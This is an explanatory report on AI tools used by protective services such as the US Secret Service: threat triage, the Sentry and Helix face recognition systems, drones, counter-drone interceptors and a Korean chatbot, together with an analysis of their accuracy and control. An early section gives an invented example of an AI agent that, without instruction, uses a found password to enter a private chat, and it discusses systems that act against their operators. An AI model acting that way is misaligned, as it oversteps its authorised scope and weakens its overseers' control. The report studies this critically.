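# Capability and Control in Government AI That Protects Officials

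## What protective services do and why control of their AI matters

A protective service is a state body that guards officials, known as its protectees, and the places they use. The best known is the US Secret Service, part of the Department of Homeland Security, which guards the president, the vice president, their families, former presidents, major candidates and visiting heads of state. Protective services have begun to use artificial intelligence for tasks such as sorting threats, recognising faces, watching camera feeds and stopping drones. An AI system that guards a leader has to be good at the job, and the people responsible for it have to be able to direct, limit and stop it. One design can sometimes meet both needs, but sometimes making the system more capable makes it harder to control, or the reverse.

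Countries organise protection differently. The US Secret Service investigates financial crime as well as protecting officials. In *Secret Service* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, identified 13 other federal bodies with protection duties. One of them, the State Department's Diplomatic Security Service, guards the secretary of state. South Korea has a dedicated Presidential Security Service, whose chief the president appoints, with police and army units posted around it. Britain has no separate agency. Officers of London's Metropolitan Police, an ordinary police force, guard the prime minister and the royal family. These arrangements determine who can give orders to the guards, and will also determine who can give orders to their software.

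### From a threat to an attack

Protection usually starts with something a person has said or posted. *How the Secret Service investigates threats before they become attacks*, on the trade site Police1, describes the routine. The agency's Protective Intelligence Division receives the threat and checks a database of past and open cases for a link to a person or group it already knows. Investigators then search criminal and intelligence records, gather what they can from social media and online providers, and interview people around the subject, including doctors and local police. They try to determine whether the person intends violence and could carry it out. The case may end in an arrest or prosecution, or in a mental health commitment if the threat came out of a crisis.

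Much of this work is reading and matching, which software does quickly and in bulk. Judging intent is harder to hand over to software. As Police1 notes, local officers often have information that never appears in a federal database, and a program that searches only federal records will miss it.

Before a protectee travels, the service secures the site in an operation it calls an advance. GAO reports that a lead advance agent connects the protectee's own bodyguards with the local field office and walks through the site with local police. A site agent lists the site's weak points and decides what people and equipment each one needs. According to the Secret Service's *How Protection Works*, advance teams also look at hospitals and evacuation routes, set up checkpoints, and restrict access before the protectee arrives.

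At the checkpoints, officers of the agency's Uniformed Division screen visitors with walk-through metal detectors, called magnetometers. In a statement on its protective mission, the Secret Service (2018) said that it makes sure everyone entering a site is screened for weapons, and that it is not responsible for disruptions inside unless they directly endanger a protectee.

If all of this fails, the bodyguards respond. The White House Correspondents' Association dinner at the Washington Hilton on April 25, 2026 shows how little time they get. According to the Justice Department's *Indictment Charges Cole Tomas Allen with Attempt to Assassinate the President*, a man with a pump-action shotgun sprinted through a magnetometer one checkpoint away from the president, ran towards the stairs to the ballroom and shot a Secret Service officer in the chest. The officer fired back five times, the man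 fell, and police arrested him. He has pleaded not guilty. Inside the ballroom, agents rushed the president and vice president away from the head table. Bodyguards pushed several cabinet members to the floor and covered them with their bodies. *Trump's security again faces scrutiny after press dinner shooting* (2026), a Reuters account in The Straits Times, adds that some protectees left almost at once while others stayed in place for minutes.

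The same account describes the gap in the site plan. Guests had to pass a metal detector to reach the ballroom, but they needed only a ticket to enter the hotel, which was also open to its other customers, including the suspect.

### The pressure for more capability

The dinner came less than two years after a worse failure. On July 13, 2024, at a campaign rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, a gunman on a nearby roof grazed Donald Trump's ear, killed one man in the crowd and wounded two others. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) found that he had evaded detection for nearly 45 minutes. Local police were talking about him on the radio the whole time. The Homeland Security inspector general, an internal watchdog, counted 102 local transmissions that never reached the Secret Service because the two forces had not set up a joint communications room. Five phone calls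 and three text messages got through, according to The Straits Times' *Watchdog faults Secret Service for missing 102 radio calls*. The agency was also short of more than a fifth of its staff that year, according to NOTUS's *The Secret Service Risked 'Mission Effectiveness' with Understaffing, Watchdog Says*.

Meanwhile the caseload has grown. Secret Service director Sean Curran told CBS News, in *Secret Service's deputy head says drone swarms are a "huge problem"*, that cases involving full-time protectees have risen 40% in a year, and the agency has recorded 10,000 threats so far in 2026. Those are the agency's own numbers, and posting a threat online takes little effort, so they are better evidence of workload than of danger. Still, an agency with too few people and 10,000 threats to read has an obvious use for software that can read them, and after Butler any director would find it hard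 to turn down a tool that might spot a man on a roof. It is less clear whether AI would have helped at Butler, because police had already spotted the man, while the Secret Service lacked a shared room and a radio to communicate with them.

### Capability, controllability and three ways to fail

Capability here means how well a system performs its protective task under real conditions, including speed and accuracy. Butler shows why real conditions matter. The gunman flew a drone over the site for between eight and nine minutes that afternoon, but the Secret Service's counter-drone system there was not working. FedScoop's *Subpar Secret Service drone defense flagged in Trump assassination attempt report* recounts the inspector general's finding that a single operator, trained only in an informal 20-minute session, spent hours on the phone trying to fix the system while the vendor had few staff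 on duty because it was a weekend. The fault was a broken ethernet cable rather than an AI error, but the system still had no capability during that flight, whatever it could do in a demonstration.

Controllability is the degree to which authorised people can direct, limit, correct and stop a system. A system that accepts commands from anyone with the password is therefore badly controlled, even if it is easy to steer. A system's authorised scope is the set of tasks, data, places and actions that the responsible authority permits. The operator is the person or unit inside the state that uses or commands the system.

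With those terms, we can distinguish three kinds of failure. They can look alike from outside, so we give each a name and an invented example.

An error is a failure at the task. For example, a camera at a gate might wrongly match a guest's face to the photograph of a man who has mailed death threats, leading officers to drag the guest out of the line. The camera might also fail to flag the man himself when he walks past.

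Overreach is action outside the authorised scope. Suppose a service assigns an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks without supervision at each step, to read public posts about a protectee. The agent finds a password in an old case file and, without being told to, uses it to enter a private chat group. This is overreach even if the agent finds a genuine plot there.

Misuse is the operator's failure, and it can happen when the system works correctly. For example, an official could ask the camera system for the names of everyone who attended an opposition rally, and the system could supply them accurately and on time.

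A system might start flagging hecklers, whom the agency's 2018 statement puts outside its task unless they endanger a protectee. It might be mistaking shouting for the start of an attack (error), it might have widened its own watch list (overreach), or someone in the protectee's office might have asked for the hecklers' names (misuse). The output is the same in each case, so an investigator can identify the cause only from a record of what people told the system to do and what it then did. Accuracy tests help with error but are nearly useless against misuse. A more accurate system makes misuse worse because it identifies the hecklers correctly.

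The remedies can also work against each other. The natural remedy for overreach is to build a system that does only what its operator orders. Such an agent would stay out of the private chat group, but it would also compile the list of rally-goers if ordered to. Human staff can make such an order harder to carry out. They can refuse, stall, ask for it in writing or tell a journalist, and a large surveillance job needs many of them to cooperate. An obedient program removes most of these obstacles and lets one person do the work of the whole office.

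A system that declines improper orders has to judge which orders are improper, and it may judge wrongly during an armed attack. If its makers also let it act against its operator on its own view of the law, they have deliberately built in overreach. A partial solution is to set limits that don't depend on the system's judgement or the operator's good intentions. For instance, a search of rally footage might require a second official's consent and be recorded in a log that neither official can edit. This protects against a single bad operator, but it does much less if the second official answers to the first, or if the person at the top wants the search done.

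Control does not always reduce capability. Agency policy required counter-drone operators to test their equipment the day before an event, but the Butler operator did not start until the morning of the event. If the cable was already bad on July 12, following the rule would have left a day to replace it. Such a rule constrains the operator but makes the system work better. A rule that a person must approve every action against a drone does reduce capability, because the drone keeps flying while the operator waits for approval.

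### A person, an office and a constitutional order

Whether an order is improper depends on what the service exists to protect, which is not obvious. One possible answer is a particular person. The agency's deputy director, Matthew Quinn, told CBS News that "the priority is the president" and that everyone else on the scene, including his own agents, comes after.

Yet the rules suggest that agents serve the office, not only the person who holds it. Protection is mandatory for the president and vice president, while everyone else may decline it, according to the Secret Service's *Protecting Leaders*. The president cannot refuse, presumably because the country has its own interest in whether its president is alive and free to act. A former president, who holds no office, may refuse. The agents' authority also comes from statute. The U.S. Code's *Powers, authorities, and duties of United States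 Secret Service* lists whom they may protect and places them under the direction of the secretary of homeland security. Agents and a protectee's staff sometimes disagree, and after Butler the Secret Service adopted a policy on how to handle such conflicts and when to document them.

The president's office is part of a constitutional order, the rules by which people gain, use and lose power. Protecting the president from a gunman also protects the office and the order, so guards don't need to distinguish between them. They do need to when the president is in conflict with the rules, such as when he loses an election and refuses to leave, or when a court orders his arrest, as happened in South Korea. Guards loyal to him personally will then block the police at the gate, while guards who serve the constitutional order will let them in and perhaps stay beside him to keep him safe.

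The instruction "protect the president" leaves open what protection requires in a particular situation. A human guard decides that on the day, with whatever training and conscience he has. For an AI system, either the designers decide in advance, in rules that other people can read and dispute, or the operator decides during the crisis.

### Why outsiders can judge so little

Protective services have good reason to keep their methods secret. An attacker could use a published list of a camera network's blind spots to avoid being seen. The Secret Service's *How Protection Works* states the agency's policy of generally not discussing its methods, to keep its protectees safe. When the press reported in 2026 that the president had secretly switched aircraft and left a decoy to fly without him, Curran complained to CBS News that the story "takes some of our tactics away".

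The same silence extends to error rates, the real limits of a system's scope and the searches that operators run. After Butler, the Secret Service shared a classified report on its own inquiry with Congress and other overseers, and gave the public its *Mission Assurance Inquiry Summary* (2024). Official watchdogs have more access than the public, but they have also had trouble getting it. FedScoop reported that the DHS inspector general said in 2026 that the Secret Service had delayed access to two of its record systems for more than 130 days. The Secret Service replied that it had no duty to give direct access to them. In an earlier letter, the inspector general's office complained of delays and denials across the department since 2021.

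Even full access would leave some questions open, because attacks are rare. GAO counted 83 security incidents between fiscal years 2015 and 2025. The agency changed its protection policies in response to 25 of them, and its rules did not require anyone to record why the other 58 called for no change. Drone incidents from 2015 to 2021 were among those that led to no policy change, and the agency had no policy on civilian drones until after the Butler gunman had flown one. A year without an attack is also hard to interpret, because the guards may have deterred someone or nobody may have tried.

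The number of attacks does not show whether a protective AI system works, let alone whether it stays within its scope or serves proper ends. Judging that requires tests and records, and protective services publish hardly any. Most of the available evidence comes from police forces, armies and general-purpose AI, and it applies imperfectly to protective work. For example, a detective who runs a face search after a robbery can take a day to check the result, while an officer at a magnetometer has a few seconds.

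## The AI tools protective services use

According to FedScoop's *Secret Service begins recruiting for AI working group*, the US Secret Service already uses AI to identify number plates, recognise faces and do "other threat analysis". Press reports and privacy documents describe the facial recognition tools in some detail, but outsiders know much less about the threat analysis, which is more central to the agency's job.

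### Threat analysis

Most of the threats in the Secret Service's growing caseload now begin online, officials said in WTOP News' *Secret Service warns of high threat levels before White House Correspondents’ Dinner* (2026). A person can draw the agency's attention without threatening anyone, because agents also look for behaviour such as obsessive fixation, stalking, escalating grievances, delusions or an unusual interest in violence. They treat a reported threat as potentially credible until they have finished assessing it.

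*US Secret Service warns of 'highly volatile' threat environment* (Güngör, 2026) reports that Lina Alathari, who heads the Secret Service's National Threat Assessment Center, told reporters that 25 years of research had turned up "no one specific profile" of an attacker. A program therefore can't just compare each new subject with a typical attacker. Software could more easily help with simpler tasks, such as sorting the day's posts by urgency or finding that a name also appears in a six-year-old case. The agency's case database, which Police1 names as the Protective Threat Management System, already holds the material for that kind of search.

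It is harder to establish whether the agency runs such a program. Chris Kraft, its chief information officer and chief AI officer, has talked about the idea several times. *AI offers Secret Service unique mission enhancements, official says* (Graham, 2026) quoted him as saying that AI "can help us" investigate and monitor threats and find correlations between scattered pieces of information. The quote describes what AI could do, so it doesn't show that the agency has bought any such tool.

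In Federal News Network's *Power in modern automation* (2026), Kraft also described AI agents that take lower-level actions on their own and recommend higher-level ones for a person to approve, under criteria the agency sets beforehand. He was describing what federal agencies could build, not a tool his investigators already had. In threat work, such an agent might file a duplicate report on its own but need a person's approval to close a case.

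Deciding which actions count as low-level is difficult. Even a seemingly clerical step, such as marking a post "low priority," in effect closes the case without human approval if the queue is so long that nobody reaches the low-priority posts. An agency that adopts Kraft's arrangement would need to check a sample of the posts the software ranked lowest as well as those it ranked highest.

There is firmer evidence of a purchase. A September 2023 Secret Service memorandum set out a requirement for OpenAI's services, delivered through Microsoft's Azure cloud. 404 Media obtained the memorandum through a freedom of information request and reported on it in *The Secret Service Spent $50,000 on OpenAI and Won't Say Why*. The agency sought access to a general-purpose language model but declined to disclose the use, so the public cannot tell whether it used the model to read threats, to draft memos,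 or not at all.

The Secret Service has deployed software that reads number plates from poor-quality photographs and video, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Secret Service is embedding AI experts across the agency*. Investigators can then trace the probable registration to a vehicle and its owner. An unclear plate may fit several registrations, though, and the wrong one would lead investigators to an unrelated person. Nextgov/FCW does not report whether an investigator has to confirm a reading before acting on it.

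Kraft is recruiting an initial AI team of ten people for a workforce of about 8,000. He told Nextgov/FCW that he saw value in having experts as federal employees rather than only as contractors. In-house expertise affects control as well as capability, because staff who cannot test or repair a product depend on its vendor, as the counter-drone operator at Butler did.

### Sentry: from a face to a name

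Sentry is a phone app for identifying people an officer meets. The fullest public account is a Bloomberg report, published in The Straits Times as *US Secret Service testing face scanning app to probe, stop threats*. An officer scans someone's face or fingerprints with the phone's camera. The app compares the scan with large government databases, including the State Department's passport photographs, and returns a possible identity.

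Face recognition software finds the face in an image and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that represents its features. It then measures how similar that template is to each one in a database and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a set score, called the match threshold. Lowering the threshold makes false matches more likely, while raising it makes the software miss more people who are in the database.

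The Secret Service is piloting the Sentry app with 25 Uniformed Division officers in Washington, who mostly guard buildings, including the White House and foreign embassies. The agency finalised the agreement for the app on May 18, 2026, less than a month after the shooting at the Washington Hilton. It will use the pilot to decide whether to deploy the app more widely.

The app would probably have made no difference at the Hilton, where the attacker sprinted through the checkpoint. An officer can scan a person only if they stand still, or at least stay close, for long enough. Sentry suits slower encounters, such as with a man who keeps returning to an embassy gate and gives a different name each time. Identifying him would let the officer check whether the agency already has a case on him.

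An agency official, who spoke to Bloomberg on condition of anonymity, described several limits:

- Officers are "mostly" required to ask for the person's consent.
- They scan one specific individual and do not sweep a crowd.
- They complete training first, and always use the app together with other tools and sources of information.
- Photographs and data from Sentry do not feed back into the databases that immigration agents search with their own version of the app.

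The word "mostly" allows exceptions, and the report does not explain when an officer may scan a person who refuses. Consent also means less when an armed officer asks for it at the White House fence. The promise about immigration agents restricts the flow of data in only one direction. Sentry itself draws on many of the same databases as Mobile Fortify, the app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses, and both run on infrastructure that belongs largely to Customs and Border Protection. A wrong name attached to a photograph in a shared database could therefore mislead officers using either tool.

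Nathan Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union objected to the spread of the technology itself, telling Bloomberg that a power of this kind "lends itself to a kind of checkpoint society". Quinn answered that the growing number of threats calls for new technology, and that the agency has to balance its use against privacy and civil liberties. Twenty-five phones are too few to create a checkpoint society, but there is already one example of the spread Wessler worries about, since the protective tool was built on the infrastructure of Mobile Fortify, which began as an immigration tool.

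Biometric Update's *Secret Service tests mobile FRT app as federal biometric policing expands* lists what remains unpublished about Sentry: the vendor, the match threshold, the legal standard for a scan, how long the agency keeps the images and how a misidentified person can appeal. No separate privacy assessment for the app is public either.

The Secret Service made stricter promises in an older document, a 2024 privacy assessment, but it isn't clear that they apply. The agency said that its Office of Investigations did not use face recognition to surveil the public, did not use commercial face recognition services and would not buy devices that analyse live video. Investigators could submit a photograph or video still from a case for comparison with government databases, chiefly the Department of Homeland Security's IDENT, according to Biometric Update's *New PIA for US Secret Service's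 use of facial recognition raises questions*. They had to treat any match as a lead and find other evidence before acting.

The 25 officers with Sentry belong to the Uniformed Division, a different part of the agency from the investigators. If the 2024 promises bind only the investigators, the Secret Service can keep them all while other officers do what the document appears to rule out.

### Helix: from a list to a camera

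Officers use Sentry to identify an unknown person by their face. Helix searches the agency's cameras for people the agency has already listed.

The Secret Service began to consider a face recognition pilot at the White House in August 2014 and started one in December 2018, according to Biometric Update. Software took video from selected cameras in the complex's Crown CCTV network, detected the faces of people passing on streets and pavements, and compared them with a small gallery of images of employees who had volunteered. In 2019 Joseph Di Pietro, then the agency's chief technology officer, told Congress that such a system might provide early warning when someone with a record at the agency approached a protected site. After collecting data for six months and then analysing it, officials decided not to use the system and deleted the data.

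The camera network continued under a new name. In April 2025 the department listed "USSS HELIX, formerly operating as CROWN CCTV P3C" in an appendix to a general document on surveillance cameras, according to HSToday's *DHS Privacy Assessment Reveals Scope of Secret Service HELIX Surveillance System*. The agency has not disclosed when the cameras became an analytical system, and it did not publish a dedicated privacy impact assessment until the summer of 2026. In these assessments, US agencies describe the personal data a system uses and the risks and safeguards.

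FedScoop's *Secret Service reveals new surveillance system amid slowdown in privacy impact assessments* quotes that document at length. Helix collects video of individuals, face images and templates, and number plates, along with the time and place of each record. It draws on security cameras at protected locations and existing image collections. The agency uses it to monitor areas such as the White House complex and around the Capitol, and the cameras also cover adjacent public streets, pavements and parks.

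Helix is more than a camera network because it joins these records in one place. Suppose a car drives past the White House at nine in the evening. One camera records the plate and another records the driver's face. If the stored records show the same car on the three previous evenings, an analyst may have found someone studying the guards' routine. The same search could reveal that a journalist met a White House employee on each of those evenings. The Secret Service acknowledged in the assessment that linking the data affects privacy more than the original collections did, and it listed tracking people's movements among the risks.

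The Secret Service says that it performs face recognition "only" on people of interest, which is the most important limit on the system. Its Protective Intelligence and Assessment Division manually creates and uploads the galleries of these people from photographs that the agency holds, according to Kimery (2026), in *DHS privacy assessment reveals scope of Secret Service HELIX surveillance system*.

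The rule restricts whose name the system can report. To pick a listed man out of a crowd, software normally has to detect and measure the faces around him too, as it did in the 2018 pilot. A passer-by who is on no list may still have her face compared with the gallery, even if the system reports nothing about her.

The restriction is still useful because, if staff have to add each photograph themselves, adding everyone at a demonstration to the list takes labour, and several people may learn of it. But the assessment does not precisely define a person of interest, and under a loose definition the division could add a heckler without breaking any written rule. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked FedScoop, "If you're showing up to protest, are you now a person of interest?" Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, accepted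 that the agency has a legitimate job to do but worried about misuse or an overly broad reading of the term.

After a match, an officer would presumably decide whether to watch the person, approach him or do nothing, but FedScoop's account of the assessment does not cover that decision. It does cover Helix's user logs, which record when users log in, export material and make certain data requests. The agency may review these logs for misuse, but the assessment does not explain how it will carry out audits. The system collects no audio or Social Security numbers. The agency accepts that it cannot fully remove the risk of false matches, and a person has no direct way to contest how Helix processes his data.

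Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that Helix was no "rogue dragnet", citing its relatively short retention periods and fairly narrow purpose. But he called the assessment "pretty weak as an actual check" because the safeguards rest almost entirely on internal policy, training and access rules. HSToday lists how long recordings are ultimately kept among the unanswered questions. The two views may be compatible, because a recording can expire in Helix after an officer has exported a copy to a case file elsewhere.

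The law does not always require agencies to get a warrant before they use number-plate readers or drones in public spaces, as GAO noted when it reviewed such technology at the Secret Service and two other agencies. For a pedestrian near the White House, the limits on Helix are therefore mostly ones that the Secret Service has set for itself and could relax.

### Drones that watch

The Secret Service had no drone of its own in the air at Butler, but it now keeps several beside the White House. *Trump says his ballroom will house a drone port*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, says the drones are stored in four grey weatherproof boxes on a Treasury Department building next to the complex. They carry cameras and sensors but no weapons. Officers can order a launch to look at a possible threat before anyone walks up to it.

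Hundreds of American police agencies use drones in this way, under the name "drone as first responder". Police drones often have AI software that steers around obstacles or keeps a moving target in view. The Secret Service has shown drones made by Skydio in a video about its work, but declined to discuss the specifics of its operations, so it has not confirmed which of these functions its officers use. Which ones they use matters for control, because tracking software lets one officer tail a person across the city, which would otherwise take a team. Obstacle avoidance makes the aircraft safer and involves no decisions about people.

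President Trump wants a much bigger drone port on top of the new White House ballroom. He has illustrated the plan with AI-generated images that include armed troops and drones carrying missiles. His lawyers filed some of the images with the Supreme Court because the administration defends the construction partly on national security grounds. The Secret Service says its existing docks are separate from this plan.

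The armed port remains a political claim. The White House has not disclosed what kinds of drones the building would hold or what they would do. In August 2026 the Supreme Court allowed construction to continue while the legal challenge proceeds, but that decision does not establish what drones the building would hold. Matt Sloane, a co-founder of SkyfireAI, which makes software for public safety drones, also doubted the military logic, telling the Associated Press that a drone close enough to the White House to need interception has "already gotten too far".

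### Stopping a hostile drone

The Secret Service has a machine for catching drones in the air. CBS News describes it as a drone hunter, guided by AI and radar, that disables a hostile drone and captures it with a net. A system like this takes in radar returns, separates a drone from other moving objects, predicts its path and steers the interceptor into range. Distinguishing drones from other objects is not trivial. At a dinner in the Rose Garden in May, Trump told his guests that he had mistaken a low-flying bird for a drone.

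A net has some advantages over jamming, the more common method, which drowns out the radio signals a drone depends on. Jamming can also disturb the communications and satellite navigation of passing airliners, according to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026). Jamming does little against a drone steered through a long fibre-optic cable, because there is no radio link to break. According to Güngör, the agency's leaders acknowledged at a briefing in July that fibre-optic drones were among the developing threats. Curran said at the briefing that detection and mitigation equipment now travels with the president, and that some of it was in use on American soil for the first time.

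Several drones at once are harder to stop, and Quinn conceded to CBS News that the agency has not solved this problem. An interceptor that has to chase and net each target can easily run out of time or nets.

It is unclear how much the agency relies on the interceptor. CBS News lists it among the agency's new tools but does not report how often it has flown on a real mission or who authorises a launch. RedState's *Secret Service No. 2 Just Resigned* (2026) identifies it as the DroneHunter, made by Fortem Technologies, and relays a claim that technical faults have prevented or delayed its full use. The claim is weak evidence because RedState is a partisan site and the original source is a RealClearPolitics reporter whose own sources are largely unnamed. RedState also reports that Quinn, who announced his resignation in October 2026, spent three years at Fortem before he returned to the agency.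 His work there is a reason to want test results from people with no tie to the company, though it does not show that the interceptor works badly or that he did anything improper.

In December 2025 the Secret Service jammed and brought down a drone at the Army-Navy football game, which the president attended. Unnamed sources in the same RealClearPolitics report said that the drone was the agency's own, and that the unit that downed it had not checked with the team flying it. Nobody has confirmed this. The Los Angeles Times reported a similar mistake near El Paso, Texas, in 2026, when the US military shot down a drone with a laser and then learned that it belonged to Customs and Border Protection.

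The laser hit what its crew aimed at, so better accuracy would not have prevented the accident. The crew needed to know whose drone it was, which radar alone cannot show. Someone has to keep a list of friendly flights and share it with the people operating the jammers and lasers. The radio problem at Butler was similar. A military task force is now installing Lattice, software that links sensors and counter-drone weapons across bases and agencies, and has assigned two radars to the Washington area in coordination with Homeland Security, according to the Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force Awards Critical Counter-UAS Contract*. Sharing this information should reduce such accidents, but any error in it will also reach everyone who relies on it.

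Mistakes of identity matter more because not every drone that enters restricted airspace is hostile. Some pilots ignore the rules or don't know them, so officers can't assume that every intruder is an attacker. During the World Cup, Homeland Security, the FBI and local partners seized more than 600 drones from restricted airspace around the matches, FedScoop reported.

Counter-drone equipment is the only category here with a publicly announced review by an outside agency. In November 2026, five departments, including Homeland Security, announced an agreement under which the Federal Aviation Administration will assess the safety risks of proposed systems, DefenseScoop reports. The FAA can recommend ways to reduce those risks and restrict the airspace if it wants more protection. The departments have not published the agreement's text, but the public description suggests that the review protects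 other aircraft and does not settle when a protective service may bring a drone down.

### South Korea's closed chatbot

South Korea's Presidential Security Service began using a chatbot in February 2026. It uses the service's own records to answer questions, cites its sources and runs on a network cut off from the internet.

Chatbots of this type usually work in two stages. A search program first finds the passages in the records that seem most relevant to the question. A language model then writes an answer from those passages and cites them. The citations let the reader check the answer, which matters because a language model can misstate a document that it cites correctly. If the reader is in a hurry and doesn't check, the citation makes a wrong answer look well supported. An officer who asks how the service secured a certain stadium last time, for example, can open the cited report and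 read what his colleagues did.

Most of the limits on Sentry and Helix, such as the rule about consent, depend on officers following them. The closed network works whatever the user types, because a chatbot with no internet connection cannot send the president's travel plans to an outside company or log in to a private chat group. It also cannot read a threat that someone posted this morning. This matters little when staff are looking up past operations, but it would make the system unsuitable for threat analysis.

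Isolating a system does not stop insiders from misusing it. The service's records may well contain the names of its staff and of people who attended past events, and an official with access could ask for those names as easily as for a stadium plan. Protection against such misuse depends on who may search which records and whether anyone reviews the searches.

The service also uses AI for X-ray screening. These systems mark shapes in a scan of a bag that resemble a weapon or another forbidden object, and a screener then decides whether to open the bag. They are among the easier protective tools to control because their task is narrow and an officer can check an alarm immediately by looking inside. A missed object is more dangerous than a false alarm, because a screener who has come to trust the software may let the bag through.

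In 2022 the service agreed on a research programme with the science ministry. The agreement shows that the service wanted new protective technology, but the guards may not have received anything the research produced, so the programme belongs with the plans rather than the tools in use.

The table sets out the tools whose use or demonstration is public, and leaves out the ballroom port and the Korean research programme.

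| Tool and status | AI output | Human decision | Disclosed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Service threat analysis (in use, details secret) | Undisclosed | Investigators judge intent, means and ability | None specific to the AI |
| Number-plate reader (deployed) | Probable registration from a poor image | Investigators decide whether to pursue it | None reported |
| Sentry (pilot, 25 officers) | Possible identity from a face or fingerprints | Officer weighs it with other information | Consent "mostly" required; one person at a time; training |
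| Helix (deployed) | Matches to listed people; links between faces, plates, times and places | A Secret Service division chooses who is on the list | Manual lists; no audio; logs of user activity |
| Docked drones (deployed) | AI functions unconfirmed; the drones supply aerial video | Officers order each launch | No weapons |
| Net interceptor (demonstrated, extent of use unclear) | Guidance towards a hostile drone | Launch authority undisclosed | Aviation safety review of proposed counter-drone systems |
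| South Korean chatbot (in use since February 2026) | Answers with cited sources | Staff can check the cited record | The service's own records only; no internet connection |

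## How accurate the tools are and what their errors cost

No error rates for Sentry or Helix are public. The closest evidence comes from laboratories, police forces and the 2024 Olympics, and its figures measure different kinds of error.

### Match thresholds and rare targets

A face recognition system's hit rate is the share of people on its list whom it catches, and a false alert is an alert about someone who is not on the list. Raising the match threshold reduces false alerts but also lowers the hit rate.

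An officer who receives an alert needs to know how likely it is to be right. Precision, the share of alerts that are right, depends on how many people in the crowd are on the watchlist as well as on the software. Suppose 50,000 people pass a camera and two of them are on the watchlist. With a 90% hit rate and one false alert per 1,000 people, the system will produce on average 1.8 correct alerts and about 50 false ones, a precision of about 3.5%. If a stricter threshold lowers the hit rate to 80% and false alerts to one per 100,000 people, the averages become 1.6 correct alerts and 0.5 false ones, and precision rises to about 76%.

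The stricter setting raises the chance of missing at least one of the two listed people from 19% to 36%, if the two misses are independent.

Assuming two listed people is also generous, since many protected events probably draw none. If one listed person attends one in every twenty events of this size, the stricter setting gives, on average, 0.8 correct alerts and ten false ones over twenty events. Precision falls to about 7% with the same software.

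A longer list also produces more false alerts, because the software compares each passer-by with every image on it. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly reports as a match. With a false match rate of one in a million and 18,000 images, roughly one innocent passer-by in 56 would set off an alert, or about 900 people in the crowd of 50,000. A search of passport photographs, like Sentry's, therefore needs a much stricter threshold than a search of a short list.

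### What laboratory tests measure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known face recognition tests, including a one-to-one test in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that, in the March 2026 results, an algorithm whose best rank was 112th among more than 350 missed 1.08% of true matches at a false match rate of one in a million. So even a middling algorithm does well on this task.

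NIST's one-to-many test, in which software searches a database for a face, is closer to watchlist work. The vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm had achieved top performance in the latest round, but that is the company's own account. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that software from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15% of people, with false positives in one search per 1,000, the looser setting in the example above. At those rates a system would find both listed people almost every time, but about 96% of its alerts would still be wrong.

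The photographs in these tests also make the software look more accurate than it would be on people walking up to a fence at dusk, who are poorly lit and not posing. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes a main dataset of 26.6 million reasonably well-controlled portraits and three smaller sets of less controlled images.

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, ran a more realistic test for the police. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of 401 volunteers who had walked repeatedly through real London crowds past police cameras in 2022. At a threshold that some police deployments have used, the software recognised the volunteers 89% of the time. It raised a false alert for about one person in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000 images,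 and one in 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800.

At those rates, the long list in the example gives about nine false alerts and a precision of 17%, while the short list gives about one and a precision of 67%. The hit rate is the same for both. A rule that keeps the list short therefore limits the operator and makes the alerts more reliable, though the system can no longer find anyone the rule removes from it.

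The false alert rates are rough because the laboratory scaled them down from results with a list of 180,000 images, and even with that list only three volunteers set off false alerts at this threshold. The volunteers walked on bright days, with instructions not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. Even so, the hit rate ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. None of the volunteers had a reason to hide, so the test doesn't measure how often the software would catch an attacker who pulls down his cap.

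The threshold also affects who gets stopped. When the laboratory lowered it from 55 to 50, false alerts differed significantly between ethnic and gender groups. With the longer list, the worst-affected group had more than one false alert per 1,000 people, and British police guidance suggests staying below that rate. A commander who lowers the threshold before a tense event could cause such a difference without knowing it.

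### Face recognition on London's streets

London's Metropolitan Police has published much more field data on facial recognition than any protective service has. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from deployments between September 2024 and September 2025. Over the same period, the cameras scanned more than three million faces against a watchlist of about 17,000 people and raised ten false alerts, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). If each arrest began with one correct alert, about 99% of the alerts were correct.

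Later figures are similar. In 2026, the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reported 12 false alerts from more than three million faces "last year". A pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, produced one false alert from more than 470,000 people.

The low false alert rate explains only part of this precision. Wanted people were also far more common than the one in 25,000 assumed in the worked example, since the police made about one arrest for every 3,100 faces scanned. The force looks for places where wanted people are common, and Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that it picked Croydon partly for its high crime rates.

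In a trial at London railway stations, the British Transport Police had scanned more than 330,000 faces by June 2026, with no correct alerts and one false one, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology, but Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports similar results at a later date, when the police had spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the system. The false alert rate was about as low as Croydon's, but the only alert by June was wrong.

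A camera outside a leader's hotel is probably more like the railway trial than Croydon, because it looks for a few people who may never come. Neither set of figures includes a hit rate, since nobody knows how many listed people walked past unnoticed. The missing hit rate matters less to a police force, which may get another chance to find a wanted burglar its camera misses, than to a protective service, which may get only one chance.

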